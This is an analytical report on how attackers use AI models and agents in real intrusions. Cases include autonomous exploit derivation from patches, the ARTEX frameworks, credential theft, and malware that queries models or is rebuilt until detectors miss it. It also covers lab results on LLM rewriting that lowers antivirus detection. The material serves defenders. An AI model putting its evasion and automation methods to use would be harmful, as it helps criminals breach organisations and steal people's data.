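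The agents copied the tokens from a store of login sessions, so one theft exposed many companies at once. Dividing 34 hours by 40 gives about 50 minutes, but this is therefore not the time the agents took to break into each company. Anthropic does not say how many of the tokens the criminals later used.

In another attack, the same criminals used a single stolen developer's token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At an enterprise software company, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The criminals claimed they could control customers' electric-car chargers at an energy company, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

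The criminals also stole victims' keys to AI services and used them to run their own agents. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Banning the attackers' own accounts does not stop this, so businesses need to guard their AI keys as carefully as their passwords.

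### An attack that missed its main target

The same report describes GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that used automation to make more attempts but did not get the result it wanted. The group previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In 2026 it turned to the AI industry and tricked the automated system that one AI vendor used for evaluations into revealing its keys. It then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using agents to search for weaknesses and try to exploit them.

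The group's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic reports that the group tried more than a dozen routes and that all of them failed, despite the speed of its agents. The campaign still harmed the first vendor, which lost working keys to several AI services.

Google reported that an espionage group, allegedly linked to China, asked Gemini to help design a framework to automate the early stages of an intrusion. The group was still trying to build the framework when Google shut down the accounts and other resources the group was using.

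### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal operation that Google reported in September 2026. It began with an apparently ordinary break-in to one organisation's cloud infrastructure. The attacker then assembled a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of instructions for agents and prepared playbooks. The agents scanned for targets and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own technical problems. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's network.

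Mandiant investigators traced the campaign, so the evidence does not depend on an AI company's usage records. Nobody has said how the attacker got into the first organisation or whether a model helped with that. It's also unclear how many of the stolen credentials still worked, or how many organisations they belonged to.

Google said at the time that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, but it changed that assessment two months later.

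### Penetration-testing frameworks in real intrusions

By autumn 2026 developers had published several frameworks for penetration testers, so attackers no longer had to build their own. The software works the same way whether or not the target's owner has given permission.

The most widely reported tool is ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer released as open-source software in July. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), attackers adopted it within weeks. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, saying that others had abused a tool meant for research and authorised testing, but many people already had copies. A search of internet crawl data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these, so the figure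 doesn't measure attacks, but it does show that withdrawing the original had little effect on the tool's spread.

Microsoft attributes the most detailed ARTEX case to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group exploited ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their IT. ConnectWise's backup service had permission to enter its customers' cloud accounts, and the attackers used stolen credentials for that service to enter them. The agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. In several cases, the group had privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

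Most of the attempts failed. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and more than 111,000 failures on 11 October alone. At that rate, 111,000 attempts take 38 minutes, so the agents must have worked in bursts that day. Nearly 98% of the recorded activity consisted of lockout responses, in which the system refuses further attempts on an account, so this old and simple defence worked against most of the attack.

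The three-hour break-ins are better evidence of what AI contributed than the sign-in rate is. A simple script can guess passwords just as fast, but in the break-ins the attackers had to understand each system and decide how to use the access they had gained. The break-ins also matter more to defenders, because a security team that reads its overnight alerts the next morning would be too late to stop the attacker from gaining privileged access.

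*AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, reports that the company's own data on the attack are consistent with Microsoft's view that an AI agent drove it. It also describes scripted tools that an operator steered, which suggests that a person was still guiding the work.

Others have used ARTEX with mixed success. The security company CrowdStrike linked it to an October campaign in which the China-based group Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine of them. Greig also mentions attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions.

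Intruders also use frameworks other than ARTEX. Examples in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) include an intruder who used a framework called CAIRN against the American aerospace sector and another who scanned organisations across Asia with a modified version of PentAGI. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers defenders guidance on this class of software. Agents running without restraint in these frameworks leave a lot of traces, which helps defenders.

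In early December, America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It named five frameworks but did not give the number of incidents or separate attempts from successful break-ins. CISA found that the attackers were using familiar methods to exploit familiar flaws, but faster and against more organisations at once. The FBI added that people were still directing the campaigns.

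### exploit_agent

Google's November 2026 report contains the strongest claim of autonomy so far. Google's analysts found data from victims and a framework they named exploit_agent on an exposed server. The framework connected several agents to both leading commercial models and models running on the attackers' own machines.

exploit_agent targeted flaws that software companies had already patched. Comparing the code before and after a fix shows roughly where the flaw was, and skilled attackers have long used this to work out exploits for machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. exploit_agent did this continuously for widely used web applications. It compared the versions, inferred the flaw, drafted an exploit and launched it, with no person directing those steps. The victims' data suggested that the operators were mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

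*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the analysts believe no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, but the sentence it quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and installing backdoors, but the published accounts don't make clear whether agents or a person ran them. Someone also had to set the system up. Its settings included a comment in Russian showing the user where to enter access keys, and such comments are the main evidence that the operators speak Russian.

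Google did not say how many victims there were or how often the exploits worked. The success rate could be low. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October fix for two flaws in the programming language PHP. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. But exploit_agent could try its drafts on real websites, so its operators could tolerate many failures if each attempt cost them almost nothing.

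Riley describes a related campaign against PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers. The campaign hit hundreds of organisations, starting four days after two flaws in the software became public. At one organisation, the intruders gained control of the whole Windows network within minutes. The security company GreyNoise tracked the campaign. Investigators believe that the attackers built their exploits with language models, but this is an inference, as it was with the zero-day in May.

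Google expects attackers to favour patched flaws over zero-days because a patched flaw leaves them much less code to examine. This makes the first days after a fix more dangerous for a company like Brackwater. The wait for a skilled person to publish an exploit used to give it some protection, but that protection shrinks if a model can draft an exploit as soon as the fix is out.

### The cases compared

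| Case | What the model did | What people did | Known result | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Reconnaissance, password theft, ransom amounts and notes | Directed the operation closely | Data theft from at least 17 organisations | Anthropic |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | 80 to 90% of tactical work | Chose targets; approved break-ins and data theft | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | Anthropic |
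| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Wrote the exploit; probably found the flaw | Planned a mass attack | No known victims | Google |
| GTG-20006, 2026 | Phishing, work inside networks, sorting of stolen data | Directed intrusions; refined the workflows | Email from at least eight organisations, drone technology | Anthropic; Microsoft for the hotel method |
| GTG-50014, 2026 | Nearly all the work in the largest token theft | Set general goals; demanded payment | Tokens from over 40 tenants, data from about 200 customers of one provider | Anthropic |
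| Six-hour credential theft, 2026 | Scanning, collection, troubleshooting | Broke into the first network; set up the framework | Thousands of credentials | Google's Mandiant |
| Storm-0940, autumn 2026 | Sign-in attempts and work inside cloud systems | Steered the tools | Privileged access at many organisations; most attempts failed | Microsoft; Huntress in part |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Derived exploits from fixes and launched them | Built and configured the system | Data from French websites; no victim count | Google |

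The investigators saw different parts of these attacks. Anthropic's usage records show what the model did more clearly than what resulted. Mandiant and Microsoft started from the victims' systems and often had to infer what the model had done. From the server that held exploit_agent, Google could see both the tool and some of the stolen data, but only what the operators had left there.

The best evidence combines the two views, but few cases have it. Independent investigators could examine the ConnectWise attack because it affected so many organisations. The GTG-1002 case still rests on Anthropic's own account. That account has become more believable since 2025 because other companies have described attackers using similar frameworks, but these later cases can't confirm the percentage it reports or the number of victims.

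### What case reports can and cannot establish

GTG-1002 is good evidence that a model can carry out most of a real intrusion against defended networks. It was reasonable to doubt this before 2025, but with the ConnectWise attack and the thefts by GTG-50014 also on record, that doubt is hard to maintain.

Published cases can't show how common such attacks are. As with the providers' reports, companies choose which cases to publish, and an agent that generates a lot of activity is easier to catch than a criminal who takes a chatbot's advice and types the commands by hand. The published cases therefore overrepresent heavy automation and miss much of the less conspicuous use of models.

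A useful estimate would report the share of break-ins investigated by an organisation in a given period that showed signs of an agent. CISA and Mandiant both handle enough incidents to publish such a figure. It would be far more informative than "numerous", though it would still be a minimum because some agent use leaves no trace.

It is even harder to establish whether the attackers needed AI. Midnight Blizzard was breaking into governments years before Claude existed, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. If Anthropic has identified these groups correctly, the model probably let them attack more targets with the same people. This throughput uplift is consistent with CISA's finding that the methods are familiar. It can still do a great deal of harm, because an attacker who can easily try two hundred organisations would breach about ten even if only one attempt in twenty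 succeeded.

Less established attackers are better candidates for capability uplift. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. With Claude's help, this person developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it against at least four sites. The hacktivist also took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform.

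In another case, two of an espionage group's Chinese-speaking operators were undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group had confirmed only some of its discoveries in its own laboratory, but the output is still remarkable given that Ablon and Bogart's experts needed a median of 22 days for a single exploit.

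Neither case involves a true novice. The hacktivist had built a custom scanning tool, perhaps also with Claude, and one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations. Both might have managed some of this work without a model, though more slowly or against easier targets. Anthropic's records cannot show what these people could have done without Claude, because the records begin when they started using it.

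## What captured malware shows about automated obfuscation

Most of the banned accounts in Guru and colleagues' study had sought help with obfuscation, but usage records don't show how many of the disguised programs reached a victim. Captured malware is better evidence of that, and security companies can examine it without help from an AI provider. They have found plenty of code that a model probably wrote, but hardly any malware that uses a model to disguise itself during an attack.

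### From a sample to an indicator

The security company ESET has published a detailed account of its investigation of PROMPTSPY, a family of Android malware. In February 2026, its researchers found four samples, or captured copies, of the malware uploaded from Argentina to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many security products at once. They took the program apart, ran it and noted which servers it contacted. One server had hosted a fake bank page. A search for that page's address led to another malicious app with the same name, icon and developer's certificate (a digital signature that identifies an app's publisher) as PROMPTSPY. ESET strongly suspects that the same people used this app to get victims to install PROMPTSPY.

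ESET then published nine file fingerprints, two domain names and three server addresses. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, but changing a single character produces a completely different one.

A company like Brackwater Pumps has nobody who could do this work, but its security software can use the results. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) make this case for indicators in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, a guide for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. They write that, among other advantages, organisations can share indicators easily, use them with limited resources and find past attacks with them.

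Fingerprinting a malicious file saves work when the same file reaches many targets. Suppose an analyst spends eight hours on a sample, and 1,000 companies later receive the same file. That works out to about half a minute of analysis per company. If the attacker sends every company a different file, the fingerprint protects nobody else, and the analysis helps other companies only if the analyst has also found something the files have in common.

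### What each indicator costs to change

The security architect David Bianco arranged indicators in a "Pyramid of Pain", according to how much trouble an attacker has in changing them. Picus Security (2023) puts file fingerprints, server addresses and domain names at the bottom, as trivial to change, and the attacker's methods at the top. The PROMPTSPY case has examples of most levels:

| Indicator | Example from PROMPTSPY | What the attacker must do to change it |
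|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | The nine published fingerprints | Make any change to the file |
| Server address | The server that controls infected phones | Rent another server |
| Domain name | The site that offered the app | Register another name and send victims there |
| Trace left in the program | The developer's certificate | Notice the trace and replace it |
| The tool itself | A remote-control component also found in an older program | Write or buy another tool |
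| Behaviour | Misuse of Android's accessibility features to read the screen and prevent removal | Find another way to do the same job |

The bottom of the pyramid is also the easiest part for defenders to use. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* explains that fingerprints and addresses are fairly easy to collect and load into security tools, whereas behaviour is harder to identify and use. But *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) points out that the higher on the pyramid a defender can detect an attack, the harder it is for the attacker to evade detection.

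Generative AI has the least effect on behaviour and little effect on fingerprints, which attackers could already change with almost no effort. It matters more for the tool itself, because writing a replacement used to take a programmer weeks.

### Malware written with a model's help

In the simplest case, a model helps write the program and is not used afterward. Huntress found an example in an intrusion on 3 June 2026, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). The intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the intruder had asked the model to repair it at least once.

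A signature is of little use against a script that an attacker uses only once. But the remote login and the theft through ordinary cloud services followed a familiar pattern that a defender could still recognise. A competent administrator could have written a similar script without AI, but the model lets someone without that skill get a new script for every victim.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI-related malware reaches real victims. Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI, including programs that merely used a chatbot's name as bait, then searched for them on computers running the company's security software and found 12. Most of the others were demonstrations, tests by security teams, or ordinary malware with an AI-themed name. The company's existing products detected all 12, mostly from their behaviour. Unit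 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs.

The figure of 12 may be out of date and too low. The data from customers' computers end in June 2025, more than a year before publication. Unit 42 searched for the samples by fingerprint, so it would have missed any files that attackers had used AI to make different for each victim. The study also can't count malware that nobody has recognised.

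Most of the 12 samples belonged to FunkSec, a ransomware family that several researchers believe a model helped to write. Unit 42 counted seven versions built between 1 and 6 January 2025, although its list of fingerprints contains eight. Unit 42 treats this pace as a sign of AI assistance, but programmers often rebuild a program several times a day, and it doesn't say how much changed between versions. The versions shared most of their code and disabled defences in similar ways. Although each had a new fingerprint, the security software raised an alert for every version that ran.

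### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Other malware contacts a model from the victim's computer. PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency team CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG, was the first such program Google saw in a live operation. CERT-UA learned of it in July 2025 from reports of suspicious emails. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the senders posed as ministry officials and wrote to government authorities from compromised accounts. According to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the malware was in an attached archive.

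PROMPTSTEAL is disguised as an image generator. Google found that, in the background, it queries an open model on Hugging Face for commands that gather information about the computer and copy documents. It runs the model's output without checking it, then sends the results to the attackers.

Conventional malware has long done the same job with built-in commands. PROMPTSTEAL requests its commands from a model, so a signature can't match them in the file, and their wording may vary from one computer to the next. But the requests are fixed, so the program's task is always the same, and a faulty command may simply fail.

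PROMPTFLUX comes closer to automated obfuscation. Google found it in June 2025 while searching VirusTotal for programs that contacted Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here*. Its developer wanted it to get new code from Gemini that antivirus software wouldn't recognise, and one version asked for a complete rewrite every hour. But the developer had disabled the function that would have replaced the old code with the new. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and couldn't compromise a network or device.

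Repeated rewriting would also be fragile, because each new version has to work and be able to produce the next one. If each rewrite had a 5% chance of breaking the program, only about 29% of copies would still work after 24 hourly rewrites (0.95^24). A better model would make fewer mistakes, but a program that spreads without supervision has nobody to fix them.

The Android malware PROMPTSPY uses the AI model Gemini to stay active on a phone. Many Android phones let the user lock an app in the list of recent apps, which makes it harder to close, but the gesture differs between manufacturers. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the screen, receives instructions on where to tap, and repeats this until the app is locked. Its other functions, including giving the operators remote control of the phone, use conventional code. Using Gemini could make the malware work on more phones, but it doesn't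 disguise the program.

ESET and Google disagree about how flexible PROMPTSPY is. ESET wrote that the model and the prompt were fixed in the code. Google later found that a separate part of the program supplied the goal, and concluded that the developers also intended to use the model for other tasks on the phone.

| | PROMPTFLUX | PROMPTSTEAL | PROMPTSPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | June 2025 | June or July 2025 | February 2026 |
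| Model | Gemini | Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model | Gemini |
| Purpose of the model | Rewriting the malware | Writing commands to collect information and documents | Keeping the app active on different phones |
| Evidence of use | None; rewriting function disabled | Attacks on Ukrainian government bodies | No confirmed victims; a probable distribution website |

PROMPTFLUX, the only one of the three meant to rewrite itself, never got beyond testing. Unit 42 likewise has not seen a meaningful shift in capabilities from AI-enabled attacks in general.

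### Why calling a model is a weakness

A program that uses a commercial model needs an access key and written instructions, and both can reveal that it does so. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe searching a year of VirusTotal uploads for such keys. They found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to Paganini (2025) in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Because a key alone is weak evidence of malice, the researchers also searched for instructions to a model and used another model to judge whether their purpose was malicious.

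This search uncovered MalTerminal, a program that prompts GPT-4 to write ransomware or a backdoor. There is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack. The prompts in such malware can also save an analyst work. In PROMPTSTEAL, for instance, an analyst can read in plain English which information the attackers want.

Defenders can also look for these calls on the network. An unfamiliar program on the finance manager's laptop that starts contacting Hugging Face is worth investigating. This clue is weaker in a company whose staff use AI services all day, because the monitoring software then has to identify which program sent each request. Older detection methods can also catch malware with an unusual design. When Akamai looked for new ways malware uses language models, the file that caught its researchers' attention already matched several detection rules.

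The provider can also cancel the key, which immediately cuts off access to the model for every copy that depends on it, even on computers whose owners don't know they are infected. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. But malware that uses the model for only one task can still do its other tasks, and PROMPTSPY's remote control works without Gemini.

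Attackers can reduce this dependence. PROMPTSPY's operators can send infected phones a new key without reinstalling the program. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, so cancelling one would also inconvenience its rightful owner. QUIETVAULT, which Google has seen in real operations, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords, so the attacker doesn't have to supply a key.

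Attackers can avoid relying on a model provider by running an open model on their own hardware or the victim's. PromptLock, an experimental ransomware program, uses this approach. But a capable model takes up many gigabytes, so it is hard to hide in an email attachment or run unnoticed on an ordinary office laptop.

### Rebuilding malware after detection

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that stole drone technology, ran the model outside its malware. According to Anthropic, the group's agents monitored whether security products detected its tools. When a tool was detected, the agents modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The group then put the new version on temporary servers for victims' devices to download.

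Malware rebuilt this way doesn't need an access key or contact a model, so the searches described above wouldn't find it. A captured copy might look like any other malware. The workflow came to light because the group used Claude, which also allowed Anthropic to interrupt it. But the group could move it to another company's model or an open one.

According to Anthropic, a new signature used to slow attackers down by forcing them to develop a new tool. It argues that AI has now "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because capable attackers can get past traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. Anthropic qualifies this claim with "at least in theory". The qualification is warranted because Anthropic doesn't report how often the group rebuilt its tools, how long this took or how long each new version went undetected.

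A simple model shows why those figures matter. Let *D* be the time security products take to recognise a new version, and *R* the time the attacker then takes to replace it. The attacker has an unrecognised tool for this share of the time:

share = *D* / (*D* + *R*)

With invented numbers, the results are:

| Situation | *D* | *R* | Share of time with an unrecognised tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers rebuild the tool by hand | 48 hours | 14 days | 12.5% |
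| Agents rebuild it | 48 hours | 2 hours | 96% |
| Agents rebuild it, but products recognise its behaviour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 33% |

In the second situation, defenders also face a new version every 50 hours instead of every 16 days, so they have almost eight times as many to analyse. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible where defenders rely on signatures and fingerprints, but weaker where they detect malware by its behaviour. Anthropic limits part of its argument to "static detections alone", meaning detections that match fixed features of a file.

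The benefit to GTG-20006 may have been smaller than the table suggests. A state group with several programmers could always prepare the next version before defenders discovered the current one, which makes *R* short even without AI. A criminal group with one programmer, or none, would gain more. The agents could also revise the malware only in response to detections that were visible to them, so a defender who quietly watched an intruder would not prompt a revision.

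The group also used other methods against signatures. Some of its malware was designed to block security updates on the victim's computer, which doesn't require AI. Rebuilding the malware did not hide the rest of the operation, because a new version would not change how the group redirected hotel guests and delivered the malware. Microsoft described that method in its report on the attacks.

Whether the burden has shifted to defenders therefore depends on what they detect and how much of their analysis they can automate. Anthropic could make its claim testable by publishing the number of rebuilds and how long each version lasted, without revealing what the agents changed.

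### AI-written decoy code

Google reported a more modest form of obfuscation in May 2026. It found that groups linked to Russia had attacked Ukrainian organisations with two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that contain decoy code, which contributes nothing to the attack and makes the program look harmless. LONGSTREAM downloads other malware, but it also includes coherent routines for unrelated administrative tasks and 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting.

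Decoy code slows down analysts, who have to work out which parts of the program matter. Malware authors used filler long before chatbots, but meaningless filler is easier to dismiss than code that appears to do real work. A model can produce large amounts of convincing decoy code with little effort from the attacker.

Google didn't measure how much the decoy code slowed analysis. If three-quarters of a program is decoy code, an analyst who reads every line has four times as much to read. The delay should be much shorter for an analyst who runs the program on an isolated machine and records what it does, because LONGSTREAM still has to contact a server to download anything.

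These samples also contained clues that helped the analysts. CANFAIL still had comments, apparently written by the model, identifying the unused blocks of code. Each of LONGSTREAM's repeated checks looks harmless, but few legitimate programs need 32 of them, so security software could look for that repetition until the attackers changed it.

### How investigators infer AI authorship

Few programs contain clues as direct as CANFAIL's comments, so investigators usually judge by style. Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. Kaye looks for comments that describe every function in the same format, log messages with uniform structure and good grammar, and emojis. People who write malware don't normally document it so carefully. Huntress noticed other signs in the script from the June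 intrusion, including a placeholder server name, several fallback methods and excessive colour in the output.

These signs are easiest to see in scripts, which analysts can often read as the author wrote them. Many other programs go through a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions and discards the comments, though log messages may survive. Analysts can reconstruct some of the source code, but much of the context is lost, and obfuscation makes the task harder. When Kaye finds an unusual obfuscation technique, she can't easily tell whether a person or a model devised it.

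The signs can also mislead. Kaye still finds placeholder names from online example code, which people copied by hand before models existed. A careful programmer may write tidy comments, and an attacker can delete a model's comments before using the script. Kaye said that in her current job she had not, to her knowledge, reverse engineered any malware written entirely by AI.

How strongly tidy comments suggest that a model wrote a script also depends on how common AI-written malware is. Suppose tidy comments appear in 90% of malicious scripts written by models and 10% of those written by people. If models write half of all malicious scripts, there is a 90% chance that a model wrote a script with tidy comments. If models write only a tenth, the chance falls to 50%.

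Neither Kaye nor Google gives figures of this kind, so Google's "high confidence" about the zero-day exploit of May 2026 was an expert judgement, not a calculated probability. An access key in a program shows that the program uses a model, but not that a model wrote it.

### What similar code does to attribution

Analysts often link attacks by similarities in their code. In Lockheed Martin's 2009 case, an identical backdoor helped link two emails to the same intruders. If many groups get code from the same few models, analysts could mistake them for one group because of a shared style that may come only from the model. If one group has a model rewrite its tools for every operation, its attacks may no longer look related, and analysts could attribute them to several groups.

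Skill has also become a less useful clue to who is responsible for an attack. Investigators could once rule out most suspects if an operation required many experts, but Anthropic says sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal". Its September 2026 cases partly support this, since they include an individual hacktivist and a state espionage group that both used AI agents to attack several organisations.

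Language can still help identify malware developers, but it is easier to fake now that a model can write messages in any language. ESET found messages in simplified Chinese in PROMPTSPY, along with a disabled debugging function that explained Android events in Chinese. It concluded with medium confidence that the developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment. The disabled function is reasonable evidence, because most people planting a false clue would choose something easier to find.

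Investigators therefore have to rely more on evidence from outside the code. Anthropic's attribution of GTG-20006 draws on the fact that an operator spoke Russian, and on the group's methods and targets. ESET used a web page and a certificate to connect PROMPTSPY with the other malicious app. Rewriting a program's code doesn't remove any of this evidence, but the evidence isn't always conclusive. CERT-UA attributed PROMPTSTEAL to APT28 with only medium confidence, while Google later named the group without qualification.

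Mass production can make the apps in some campaigns easier to link to each other. Kaye's team investigates advertising fraud, where criminals who once used tens of apps in a campaign now use hundreds. Many of these apps look mass-produced or share technical features, so an analyst who recognises one can use it to find the others.

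## Laboratory tests of obfuscation, detection and reverse engineering

When investigators capture malware that a model has rewritten, they rarely have the earlier version, so they can't tell how many security products would have caught the original. In a laboratory, researchers have both versions and can scan them with the same products. Researchers also test the defenders' side by giving people and models an unfamiliar program without its source code, then measuring how much each understands and how quickly.

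### How much rewriting lowers detection

In early tests, models could rewrite malware but often broke it. In one test summarised in *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), researchers asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for 100 variants of each of four kinds of malware. Only 211 of the 400 variants compiled into working programs. The researchers then tried 160 variants on six antivirus products. The products did worst against fileless malware, which runs without leaving an ordinary program file on the disk. They were more likely to identify ransomware by its behaviour.

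In December 2024 Unit 42 published a test in which generative AI rewrote malicious JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. After each rewriting step, a separate tool checked that the script still behaved as before. Unit 42 ran the scripts through its own malware classifier, a program trained on examples to tell harmful files from harmless ones. According to The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024), the rewriting changed the classifier's verdict from malicious to benign 88% of the time. Fewer of the products on VirusTotal detected the rewritten scripts than the originals. Unit 42 aimed the rewriting at its own classifier and could consult it freely, so an attacker without that access would probably do less well.

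*LLMalMorph* (2025) makes a more detailed comparison, using Windows malware. The researchers took the source code of ten malicious programs and had an open model rewrite parts of it, producing 618 variants. On VirusTotal, the detection rate fell by an average of 31% for one simple program and by 10 to 15% for three more complex ones. These reductions are relative, so if 60 of 70 products detected the original, a 15% reduction would mean that 51 still detected the variant. On a second scanning service, the rate fell by 8 to 13% for four programs. Of the 618 variants, 449 had a lower detection rate than the original.

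Some variants probably escaped detection because the model had broken them. For four of the programs, the researchers report that at least 66% of the variants that evaded detection still did what the original did. Up to about a third may have been useless to an attacker, and missing a broken program isn't really a failure of the scanner. When a variant wouldn't compile, a researcher with malware experience repaired it by hand. The stronger models of 2026 would probably need less help.

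Models can also write new malware instead of rewriting old programs. *MalGEN* (2025) scanned such samples with more than 75 products on VirusTotal. On average, between 3.8% and 7.1% of the products flagged a sample, depending on which model had written it. These rates are very low, but there are no earlier versions of the samples to compare them with, and a new file matches no existing fingerprint even if a person wrote it. Measuring the model's contribution would require scanning new human-written malware at the same time.

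### One classifier is not a whole defence

*LLMalMorph* also tested its variants on a single classifier, and for some programs up to 91% of the attempts to fool it succeeded. The same study found only a modest drop in detection on VirusTotal. A single classifier relies on one set of learned features, so a change that hides those features can fool it repeatedly. Few changes will fool all of the dozens of products on VirusTotal, because they use different signatures and models.

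However, the average can hide a serious loss, because most companies rely on one main security product. If the number of products that detect a program falls from 60 to 51, customers of the nine that no longer detect it lose this protection completely.

VirusTotal tests only part of a defence. The products there rely mainly on signatures and static analysis (examining a file without running it). On a company's own computers, security software can also watch what a program does after it starts. Other tools record which servers it contacts and any unusual use of an employee's account.

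Suppose a rewritten program has a 90% chance of evading Brackwater's file classifier, a 40% chance of evading the software that monitors behaviour, and a 50% chance that its network traffic and account use look normal. If these chances are independent, the program gets past the whole defence 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5), so the classifier's failure rate greatly overstates the defence's.

If the original program had only a 10% chance of passing the classifier, it would have got past everything 2% of the time. Rewriting it therefore makes the attacker nine times as likely to succeed, although most attempts still fail. In practice, the chances of passing each obstacle aren't independent, because an intruder who disables the security software removes several obstacles at once.

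### Retraining detectors on rewritten code

Defenders can use the same models to make training data. After its 2024 test, Unit 42 retrained its JavaScript classifier on tens of thousands of rewritten samples and deployed it. The company says the new version detects thousands of new phishing and malware pages a week. That shows the classifier is useful, but not how many of those pages the old version would have missed.

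*Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) compares detectors with and without special training. These detectors classify an Android app by its call graph, a map of which parts of the program call each other. The researchers used a small open model, Phi-4-Mini, to rewrite 100 samples from the training data and 100 that the detectors had never seen.

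| Training method | Score on rewritten samples from the training data | Score on rewritten unseen samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48% | 34% |
| Best defensive training | 67% | 43% |

The defence helped more with malware the detector already knew, and even the best method failed on most of the unseen samples. With 100 samples in each group, the improvement from 34% to 43% is only nine samples, so it may be partly due to chance. The researchers don't report checking that the rewritten apps still ran. They did make the test more realistic by using a different model for the attack than for the defence, as a real attacker might. They don't claim that the result would hold for every kind of rewriting.

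*One Detector Fits All* (2025) covers altered code in general, whether or not a model made the changes. It tests a detector for malicious packages, which are harmful additions to public collections of reusable code such as PyPI. Retraining on altered packages made the detector 2.5 times as robust against the researchers' own alterations and helped it find six more obfuscated packages, an increase of 10%. The 10% increase may better reflect the improvement a defender would notice, because attackers don't limit themselves to the changes a detector was trained on.

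### Novices gained more than experts

Analysts who need to know what a detected file does usually begin with a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code. Most of the original names are missing from its output, so the analysts have to work out what each function (a block of code) is for.

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, tested whether a model helps people reverse engineer software. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs of 427 and 461 lines. Each participant could use a model on only one program, chosen at random. Participants explained in writing how someone could access a protected file, and the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The "understanding rate" was the score divided by the time taken.

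With a model, the novices' average rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, an increase of 98% before rounding. The experts' rate didn't change significantly. The study found no significant difference between novices with a model and experts, but with 24 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The experts may have gained so little because a model helped with some functions but not others. With a model, they got through standard algorithms, such as common forms of encryption and compression, up to 2.4 times as fast. But on two functions that the programs' developers had designed themselves, experts with a model took at least three times as long as those without one. The models named standard algorithms correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On other functions, models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could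 be due to chance.

Misunderstandings appeared in 20 of the 96 explanations, ten written with a model and ten without, so using a model didn't make them more common overall. But the model's suggestions led three participants to report a security flaw that didn't exist, and they spent more than twice the average time on the functions concerned. Participants who asked the model to find flaws also tended to score lower. The model may have misled them, or people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask.

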